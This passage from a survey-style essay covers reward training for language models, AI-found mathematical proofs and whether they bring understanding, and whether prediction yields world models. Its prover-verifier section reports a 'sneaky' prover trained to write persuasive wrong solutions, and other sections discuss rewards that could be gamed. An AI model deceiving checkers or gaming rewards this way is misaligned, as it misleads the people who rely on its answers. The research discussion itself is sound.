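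The narrowing at high *k* is the finding most likely to change with scale. Yue and colleagues expected that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might let reward produce new kinds of reasoning. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the leading companies don't generally release the base models behind their strongest systems. Comparing a trained model with its base model is also impossible in practice on the hardest problems, because no one can measure a base model's pass@k if it would need 10⁴⁶ attempts at a proof.

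The figure of 4 per cent may not hold either. It comes from a single model with four billion parameters and its trained counterpart, and longer training could make two such models differ at many more positions. Written reasoning could become more or less important in larger models. A larger model can solve more problems without writing anything down, so its written reasoning would matter less on easy tasks, but developers also set it harder tasks, for which it may need to write. Even among small models, the effects varied by family, with a milder loss of skills in Qwen.

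The training method uses the same calculation for models of any size, so a large model learns as little as a small one from a group of answers that are all wrong. Better base models help because they sometimes solve problems that weaker models could not, which produces correct answers to reward. Another way to get problems of the right difficulty is to have the system generate them.

### Judging research without an answer key

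Much valuable work cannot be checked automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well language models judge proposals for research on AI safety, where it may take years to find out whether an idea was good, if anyone ever does. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model has to say which one an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models' results were not statistically distinguishable from chance. These models included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest of the time at tasks with checkable results.

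To build the test, Baig and colleagues had an AI system write 135 proposals and ten researchers score them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident, and rose further when the team kept only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart. This was a sensible way to find cases with something like a right answer, but those answers are still opinions, so a model with good but unusual judgement would do badly.

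The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, the models scored 17 points higher on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Rewarding a model for answering questions as set might well produce this habit, but so might training it to follow instructions. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent.

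Reasoning for longer raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 per cent, but most of the other models gained little. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the human judges nor the models had enough to base a judgment on, since the judges had about ten minutes for each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. Each model's score also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

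Models do much better at research when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and a separate coding agent ran them. Each model had 40 hours on a single chip and could learn from one experiment before choosing the next. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the best human attempts.

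Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick and reliable checks, while in TASTE a model has to predict which idea is worth pursuing, with no experiment to correct it. The two tests therefore measure different parts of research. The same contrast appears within safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on reducing ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery, that existing tests can measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these faults, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

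Deutsch expected a fixed objective to leave out the part of thinking where we choose the question, which is also where models do worst in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took but were far behind on specific approaches. The comparison favours conventional ideas, because a good proposal that nobody pursued would count as a miss. Still, it suggests that models have difficulty with more than choosing a topic.

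Everyday work is harder to check than a math problem, and good scores are an unreliable guide here too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers one commentator's impression, which fits the pattern, that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what its user wanted.

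These comparisons can't establish that verifiable rewards caused the pattern, because the finished models were also trained on text prediction and human preferences. Judgement may also be harder to learn than mathematics by any method. A more direct experiment would be to reward copies of one base model only for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and give them a test like TASTE before and after.

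## Do proofs found by AI bring understanding, and could explanation be rewarded?

In mathematics, unlike in research planning, a computer can check exactly whether a solution is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs that met this standard for some of the most famous open problems, and mathematicians began to argue about what anyone had learned from these proofs.

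### Problems solved in the autumn of 2026

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each of the form "this or that or the other", and asks whether any assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

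2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every *c*. It shrinks very slowly, from about 0.71 for a million variables to 0.36 for 10^100, so the value of the result lies mostly in what it can teach people about hard problems.

OpenAI also settled how fast anyone can multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices, or grids of numbers. The best possible method takes about n^2.25 operations, while many researchers had expected about n^2.

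On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments, and that a prose version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

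The companies have published the proofs but very little about how they trained the models. A proof checker is an obvious source of verifiable rewards, and AlphaProof learned from one, but outsiders can't tell how much these discoveries depended on rewards and how much on human text. The amount of human guidance also varied. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report in *Quanta* that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in early October came from a single prompt.

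### "Only a tool and proxy"

The argument about the value of such proofs had started before the Riemann Hypothesis was solved. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of mathematics, which is to understand. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign of new understanding, because anyone who solved it had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then simplified those ideas over years until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies that race to solve such problems as a benchmark are pursuing the solutions without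 the ideas. Mathematicians, whose problems supply the reward in this case, are raising the general worry that rewards for solving problems may not produce understanding.

Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had already described how this could happen with the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao (2026) did not think the problem was important for its direct applications, because engineers simulate fluids well without a solution to it. He valued it for the methods that people would develop while solving it, and he feared that an AI-generated solution might spoil it as a source of further advances.

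In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why proof used to work as a proxy for understanding. They distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check without understanding them, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two nearly always came together, because no mathematician could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. AI can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a formal proof alone provides an answer but not a solution. That is partly a choice of words, but they are even-handed and consider an inspiring argument with gaps just as serious a failure.

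*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) appeared on the website Proofs and Prompts. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the standard for understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen therefore sees machine-made proofs as another tool. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people wrote every page of the original classification, so somebody once understood each part. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, nobody had understood large parts of it.

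The second respondent, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, also agrees about understanding but directs the complaint at mathematicians. Universities judge people by their publications, he argues, so it is odd to reward output for decades and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". In other words, mathematics already had a badly designed reward, but the harm was tolerable while people could publish only slowly. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI's progress will stop at proving theorems.

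Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist who did not sign, objects to ranking understanding above solving. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers describes a spectrum. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others want to understand and value problems as a means. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both. But his own best example supports the declaration. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by listing the differences between successive cubes:

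| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | |
| Differences of those | 12 | 18 | | |
| And again | 6 | | | |

He found that taking repeated differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row of *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He didn't prove this, but years later he understood the relevant algebra much better for having tried. A reward for reaching a proof would have given him nothing for that afternoon, even though he learned more from it than he would have from being handed a proof.

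The declaration and its critics mostly discuss what people gain from a proof. Whether the AI system understands the proof is a separate question, and the evidence on the two questions is quite different.

### What people have understood so far

Fortnow knows from experience that someone can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls that his adviser gave him a handwritten manuscript of an important lemma in 1985. He spent many hours confirming every step, but when the adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He understood the lemma only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof of it.

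Re-proving and simplifying a result is therefore better evidence of understanding than verifying it. The 2026 results had reached different stages by early December:

| Result | Released | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Two simpler proofs by 28 October and an elementary one within about a month |
| Matrix multiplication has exponent 9/4 | Faster method in October, proof that nothing is faster on 24 November | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method |
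| Riemann Hypothesis is true | 20 November, in about 17.5 million lines | A version of about 76,000 lines by 25 November, but no complete account for human readers |

People quickly came to understand the first result, whose proof was found by AI, though it took some work on their part. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali gave up the best possible bounds to get simpler arguments, and Fortnow advises readers to start with O'Donnell's version. Another researcher noticed that the result also gives a faster way for ordinary machines to simulate machines that can guess, the kind of new use De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a further simplification a month after the original.

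The Riemann proof is much harder to understand. On the day the proof was released, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked it as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results. Two days later, according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end.

Since then mathematicians have worked out its general shape. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and locates the difficulty in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. If a zero lay off the line, it would eventually push these sums above the bound. This last step is fairly conventional, but the estimate depends on much of modern number theory. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It still rests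 on thirteen unproved hypotheses, as Rubinstein acknowledges in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved.

People therefore understand how the estimate yields the theorem much better than why the estimate is true. Interest in the proof is strong, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a lecture on it in Cambridge on 1 December. Two weeks is also very little time to understand a proof of this size, so it is too early to call it permanently opaque.

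### Whether the system understands its proof

The best evidence that Claude understood something is the argument's central idea. Stepanov's method proves a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis by constructing polynomials that have the same zero many times. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step, which was to imitate this repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, a technique for carrying information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. To see that such a chain could serve the same purpose, a system needs to know what repetition contributes to Stepanov's argument. Claude seems to have grasped how the parts depend on one another, although Alpöge had steered the work to a point where the analogy was useful.

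The length of the first proof is evidence against understanding. On the compression account, a system that understands an argument should be able to state it briefly, and the first version was about 230 times longer than it had to be. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted the version of about 76,000 lines. But Rubinstein confirms only that the new proof is valid and reaches the same conclusions. Some of the shortening may resemble the stenographer's shorthand, since removing repeated code requires no insight into prime numbers.

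A system's explanation would be better evidence if it described the proof the system had found, but it may describe a different one. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The checker had therefore certified a different argument from the one people were reading. The same problem arises when a model writes out reasoning that its answer does not depend on.

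A more direct test would be to weaken one of the assumptions in the chain of lifts and ask the model, without letting it run the checker, which later steps would fail and whether anything could replace them. A model that understood the proof should do much better than one that had only found it by trying enormous numbers of small steps. Lean could verify the answers, so researchers could also use this test as a reward.

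### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Researchers had started to reward explanation well before these results. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), trained a large model to write solutions to school math problems that a much smaller one could check. Training went in rounds:

1. The small model, the verifier, learned from problems with known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
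2. The large model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it.
3. The verifier trained on the new solutions, including those that had fooled it, and the next round began.

Without the sneaky role, a helpful prover might learn to sound confident, because the verifier would rarely see a solution that is confident but wrong. The sneaky role soon makes any stylistic trick that works on the verifier useless, because it produces wrong solutions that use the same trick, and the verifier sees them.

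As training went on, people with little time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check, but it solved more problems than the helpful prover.

The sneaky prover's success with human readers suggests that training can teach a model to persuade as well as to explain. The reward for the helpful role measures more than persuasiveness, since the solution must also be correct and the verifier has practised spotting tricks. But it measures whether a reader can check a solution, which is possible without understanding it. The young Fortnow checked every step of a lemma he didn't understand, and Lean's core program, a far simpler checker than any language model, checked all 17.5 million lines.

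### Rewarding a teacher

Cetin, Zhao and Tang of the Japanese company Sakana AI came closer to rewarding explanation itself in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025). Their teacher is a language model that receives both a problem and its solution, and has to write an explanation that connects them. A second model, the student, then reads the problem and the explanation. The reward is roughly

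log P(solution | problem, explanation) − λ · D

where P is the probability that the student gives to the correct solution. If the explanation raises it from 1/16 to 1/2, the solution has gone from costing the student four bits of surprise to costing one. The second term stops the teacher from simply announcing the solution. D measures how far the teacher's choice of words, made with the solution in view, departs from what the student would expect after seeing only the problem. A sentence that gives away the result would score well on the first term but badly on the second, because nothing in the problem leads the student to expect it. The constant λ sets the balance. Both terms also give extra weight to the worst word as well as the average, so a long and easy explanation can't hide one baffling leap.

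A teacher that already has the solution can learn from its first attempt at even the hardest problem, unlike a model rewarded only for correct answers, because some explanations always help the student more than others.

The researchers then trained new students on the teacher's explanations. Students taught by a model with seven billion parameters did better on competition mathematics and graduate-level science than students trained with established methods that used edited reasoning from models many times the teacher's size. The teacher's explanations also helped a larger student, with 32 billion parameters.

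The reward depends on neither the student's opinion of the explanation nor whether the explanation is true. A confident tone therefore earns nothing in itself, but if someone gave the teacher a wrong solution, the formula would reward it for making the mistake seem natural. The formula also measures how well the student can reproduce the solution to the problem just explained, which a good hint might achieve without conveying any general principle. The later results on new problems are much better evidence because the explanations had to transfer to them.

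A designer could reward transfer directly, by scoring an explanation on how well the student then does on *different* problems that use the same idea. Liu's text games have this structure, since each note goes to an agent that plays a new version of the world. Rewarding transfer would take far more computation, because each explanation would need its own group of test problems. A student that already knew the idea would also make every explanation look useless.

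### Rewarding short and reusable proofs

Length is easier to measure. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite Lean proofs, rewarding shorter versions that the proof checker accepted. They needed no human examples of simplification. By rewriting each proof repeatedly, the model shortened AI-written proofs by 87 per cent on a standard set of competition problems, 57 per cent on a harder set from university competitions, and 49 per cent on another system's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Other provers improved when trained on the shortened proofs.

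A prover can't earn this reward by persuasion, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone liking the proof. But the shortest proof is often not the clearest. Lean has commands that search for routine steps automatically, so a prover can replace a page of visible reasoning with one word. The command then does the reasoning, and the reward doesn't count the command's own length. Sernau and colleagues produced two editions of the shortened Riemann proof. According to Rubinstein, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the one meant for reading has 300,000, so the compact edition would earn more under a reward for brevity.

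Progress under such a reward can also stall. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted the lines of the readable edition, which has about 480,000 by one measure. Volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes in the two days after it appeared, but its length barely changed. Dehaye, a mathematician who used to work on the zeta function, thought that progress needed a bigger step and proposed using an identity from combinatorics. The identity did not shorten the proof by itself. A reward based on the number of lines saved would give nothing for an idea like this, even if it later made a much shorter proof possible.

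Reuse may be a better guide to understanding. Suppose a 30-line argument occurs in ten proofs, taking up 300 lines. A prover that states it once as a lemma and cites it in one line each time needs only 40. If the argument occurs only once, making it a lemma adds a line. Rewarding a low total number of lines across lemmas and proofs therefore favours general ideas and penalises lemmas used only once, much as the compression formula does. Ellis and colleagues applied this principle to computer programs in *DreamCoder* (2021). Their system alternated between solving problems and rewriting its solutions to share common pieces, and it rebuilt many of the standard tools of functional programming from a few basic operations.

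Language models that store lemmas have done less well. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined two systems that kept a library of their own lemmas or functions, which their developers had credited for better scores. The systems rarely reused anything in the library, and most of the improvement seemed to come from correcting mistakes and comparing several attempts. This shows that reuse doesn't appear unprompted, but neither system was rewarded for it, so such a reward might still work.

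A careless version of that reward would be easy to exploit, for example by citing a trivial lemma in every proof. A safer version would count the lines a lemma saves, and only on problems the system had not seen when it wrote the lemma. Even then, the lemmas might be useful only to other machines. Mathematicians could judge that by trying to use them, but they may need years to find out whether a new idea is useful, so almost all of the reward would have to come from models acting as readers. Kirchner and colleagues found that, in school mathematics, what helped a small model also helped people, but nobody knows whether the same is true in research.

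## Could learning to predict supply the understanding that reward does not?

Mathematicians may need years to judge a new idea, but a model that predicts text gets an exact score on every word, because the correct word is already in the text. Marcus Hutter and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have argued that this signal can lead to understanding. Hutter funds a prize for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia because he believes that compressing it well takes intelligence. Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel that names the murderer on its last page. To give the right name a high probability, a model would have to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

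### From prediction to compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each word, keeps a fraction of the interval equal to that word's probability. After three words, the interval is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about six bits. Anyone with the same model can recover the three words from that number. The prediction errors are one, two and three bits, which also add up to six. Even for a whole book, the code is at most two bits longer than the total prediction error.

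Good compression often requires finding a rule. For example, a text might contain a million sums, each adding two three-digit numbers to give a four-digit answer (with a leading zero if necessary). A model that gives every digit equal probability needs 3.3 bits for each digit of an answer, or about 13 million bits for all the answers. A table of all 810,000 possible sums would take about 11 million bits, while a program that adds takes perhaps a few hundred. With single-digit numbers, however, there are only 100 possible sums, and a table is little bigger than the rule. Compression therefore favours rules over memorising when the data are varied. But several rules may fit the same data, and the best predictor among them may not explain the most.

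### A model trained on planetary orbits

Kepler's laws describe planetary orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The same force accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns about this force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

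They then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further, to give the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The model's answers were poor, although a model that already represented forces should have needed few examples. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and searched for formulas that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. A much simpler method that started from the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

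Models trained on moves in the board game Othello had a similar gap. Their top prediction was a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves. Nayebi describes the same kind of gap in agents that pursue goals.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the result on orbits to the fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment but left the trained model unchanged, fitting a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model. The same kind of formula applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so much of the calculation took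 place inside the model. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the fine-tuned model had lost much of its information about speed and distance.

This is a good reason to distrust the original test, but it does not show that the model had discovered Newton's law. The readings were off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula that fitted them had an extra term alongside 1/r². Even if a force can be read from the model, the model may not use it to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model would use the right concepts in a new task, and after fine-tuning it did not.

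Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a different fault in the original model, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. It had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and learned this only roughly. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model was given.

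Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law when, as in these simulations, the star's pull GM is always the same. If **r** is the planet's position now and Δt is a short time step, then

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r** − **r**(previous) − GM · Δt² · **r**/|**r**|³

With more positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The table gives the R² of linear readings from the models' internal activity.

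| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model that could use 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. The more accurate model had therefore learned Kepler's account rather than Newton's deeper one. This counts against the idea that better prediction always brings deeper understanding, but Newton's law had little chance to improve predictions on this data. The simulations left out the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A fairer test of Hutter's and Sutskever's claim would train one model on orbits, tides, falling objects and near-collisions, where a single law of force would be much shorter than a separate rule for each.

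Language models have been trained on text about all these things and about Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path of 450 points, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor. However, the instructions did not say that the numbers were forces, so a good answer required recognising where the law applied as well as knowing it. The test used models from 2025 and covered only five solar systems.

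### Prediction without a goal

Silver and colleagues objected to relying on prediction alone because even a perfect world model of a maze gives an agent no reason to prefer left or right. Language models partly avoid this problem because the people who wrote their training text had goals. A model that predicts the next move in a record of a chess game is also choosing a move. But it predicts the likely move, which may not be the best one, so a model trained on games between average players should play like an average player.

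In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that predicting the next word is not a real goal, because it does not change the world, and that language models do not learn from what happens when they act. In July 2026 he founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with his co-founder, he estimates that language models make up about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's model of it needs constant updating, and that "all learning is continual".

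The usual reply to the complaint about goals is that developers can add a reward afterwards. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how well this can work. The task was to determine whether a list of 50 binary digits contained an odd or even number of a given digit. This is easy with a running tally but extremely hard to learn to do in one step. A quarter of the training examples included the tally, and the rest gave only the answer.

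After about ten million examples, the prediction-trained model was still at chance when it gave its most likely response. It had learned to use the tally, but it copied the proportions in its data, writing the tally a quarter of the time and guessing otherwise. Rewarding correct answers soon brought its accuracy to 100 per cent. In the simplest version of this training, the model imitates only its own correct answers. Tallies are always right and guesses are right half the time, so the ratio of tallies to guesses doubles in each round. The share of tallies rises from 25 per cent to 40, then 57, then 73. Once it passes about a third, the model's most likely response is a tally.

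Here the model learned the method through prediction, and reward gave it a reason to use that method. That answers the objection about choosing actions, but shows how much the reward depends on the data. If nobody had ever written down a tally, the reward could only have reinforced guesses. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that combining prediction with reward leads to efficient learning as long as worked examples are not vanishingly rare.

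Adding a reward does less to address Sutton's complaint about experience. A model learns from the results of its own attempts during reward training, but developers usually fix its parameters before release. After that, it can adapt only through its context or notes. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games this way, which is more than Sutton's criticism would suggest. But notes can leave out a lot, as happened in Liu's chains of agents. Months of work in a changing job would be a harder test than a game.

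### LeCun's world model and cost

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, accepts that prediction provides no goals and proposes to supply them separately. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, an agent learns a world model by prediction, mostly from watching. Another module assigns a cost to each predicted state. Part of the cost is built in, like pain or hunger, and part comes from a trained critic that estimates future costs. The agent then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.

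A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, but here the agent uses it to plan. If the exit of the maze moved, an agent with a world model and a cost for distance from the exit could plan a new route as soon as the designer updated the cost, whereas the agent with the table would keep turning the wrong way. The designer still has to choose a good cost, so the problem of reward design remains.

LeCun also thinks that predicting every detail is a mistake. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and the exact movements seldom matter. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, turns each scene into a compact summary and predicts the next summary instead of the next image. A system could predict perfectly by giving every scene the same summary, but that summary would contain no information about any particular scene. Training therefore has to keep the summaries informative.

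Parts of the plan now work. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in unfamiliar laboratories by choosing actions to minimize the difference between the summary it predicted and the summary of a picture of the goal. This is still far from the full proposal, which also requires planning at several levels, from moving a hand to making a journey. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to develop world models.

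An agent can also choose badly even with a good model. Planners of this kind typically look several steps ahead, carry out only the first few and then plan again. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that if a plan is scored only at its end, the score applies to a moment the agent never reaches before replanning. The agent can therefore keep postponing its goal. Scoring the plan at the end of the steps actually taken fixed the problem on two of their standard tasks, and adding up scores along the way helped on a wider set.

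Comparisons with language models are less informative. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that predicting text and modelling an environment are different objectives. In a game they devised, agents that used an explicit model won about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for language models. But the researchers had turned the written rules into an exact simulator and trained the winning agents in it. The result shows that keeping accurate track of a game is useful, but it does not show that text prediction prevents a system from learning to do so.

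### Reward from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that introducing reward after a model has been trained to predict is too late. Most text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so a model can lower its prediction error by learning which words tend to occur together. Reward training then starts from these habits and may never move the model away from them.

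To separate reasoning from memory, they set simple tasks in two obscure programming languages. One, Brainf**k, has only eight commands, and in the other, Befunge, the program runs in any direction across a grid. The instructions included the full rules and worked examples. These are the results for the two strongest models:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainf**k: print a two-letter word | 13% | 65% |
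| Brainf**k: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainf**k: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: produce Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% |

The models could do all these tasks easily in Python, so they had not learned sorting or factorials in a form that transferred. But o1, a 2024 model that did far better in Brainf**k, was trained on prediction first and reward second, the order that Han and colleagues consider inadequate. Systems of late 2026 work out the rules of new games without instructions, which seems a harder kind of transfer, and OpenAI and its rivals still begin training with text prediction. The old scores are therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

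Han and colleagues also trained two programs to play Go on a small board. One began by imitating strong human players and the other learned by reward alone, as AlphaZero did. They report that imitation limited what the first program later discovered. The analogy with language is weak, though, because even a game of Go between two beginners has a winner, so the programs can learn from the first game. A language model choosing at random from 40,000 possible tokens would write a particular ten-token answer once in about 10⁴⁶ attempts. Han and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest starting with artificial tasks that use very few symbols, then gradually making them more like language.

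They would also limit how much text the model sees at once, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit, and give it a separate memory to consult. The orbit experiments offer some support, since the model that saw only two positions represented force most precisely. But it also predicted less accurately, so designers may have to give up some accuracy to get a more general rule.

Reward training can begin to work early in a model's training on prediction. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried reward training at points along the way. After four billion tokens, reward training raised the model's success on school math problems from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs at this stage failed. After ten billion, it worked about as well as the standard method, in which the model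 first imitates worked solutions and then trains with reward. On harder problems, including more mathematical text in the early training increased the gains from reward much more than making the model four times larger.

They also found that early reward raised the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. It fell only when the model had imitated worked solutions before reward training. This suggests that imitation may cause some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. However, 32 attempts may be too few to detect narrowing, since some of Yue's base models overtook their trained versions only after hundreds of attempts. For now the evidence favours starting reward training earlier, but it doesn't support training on reward from scratch.

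### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

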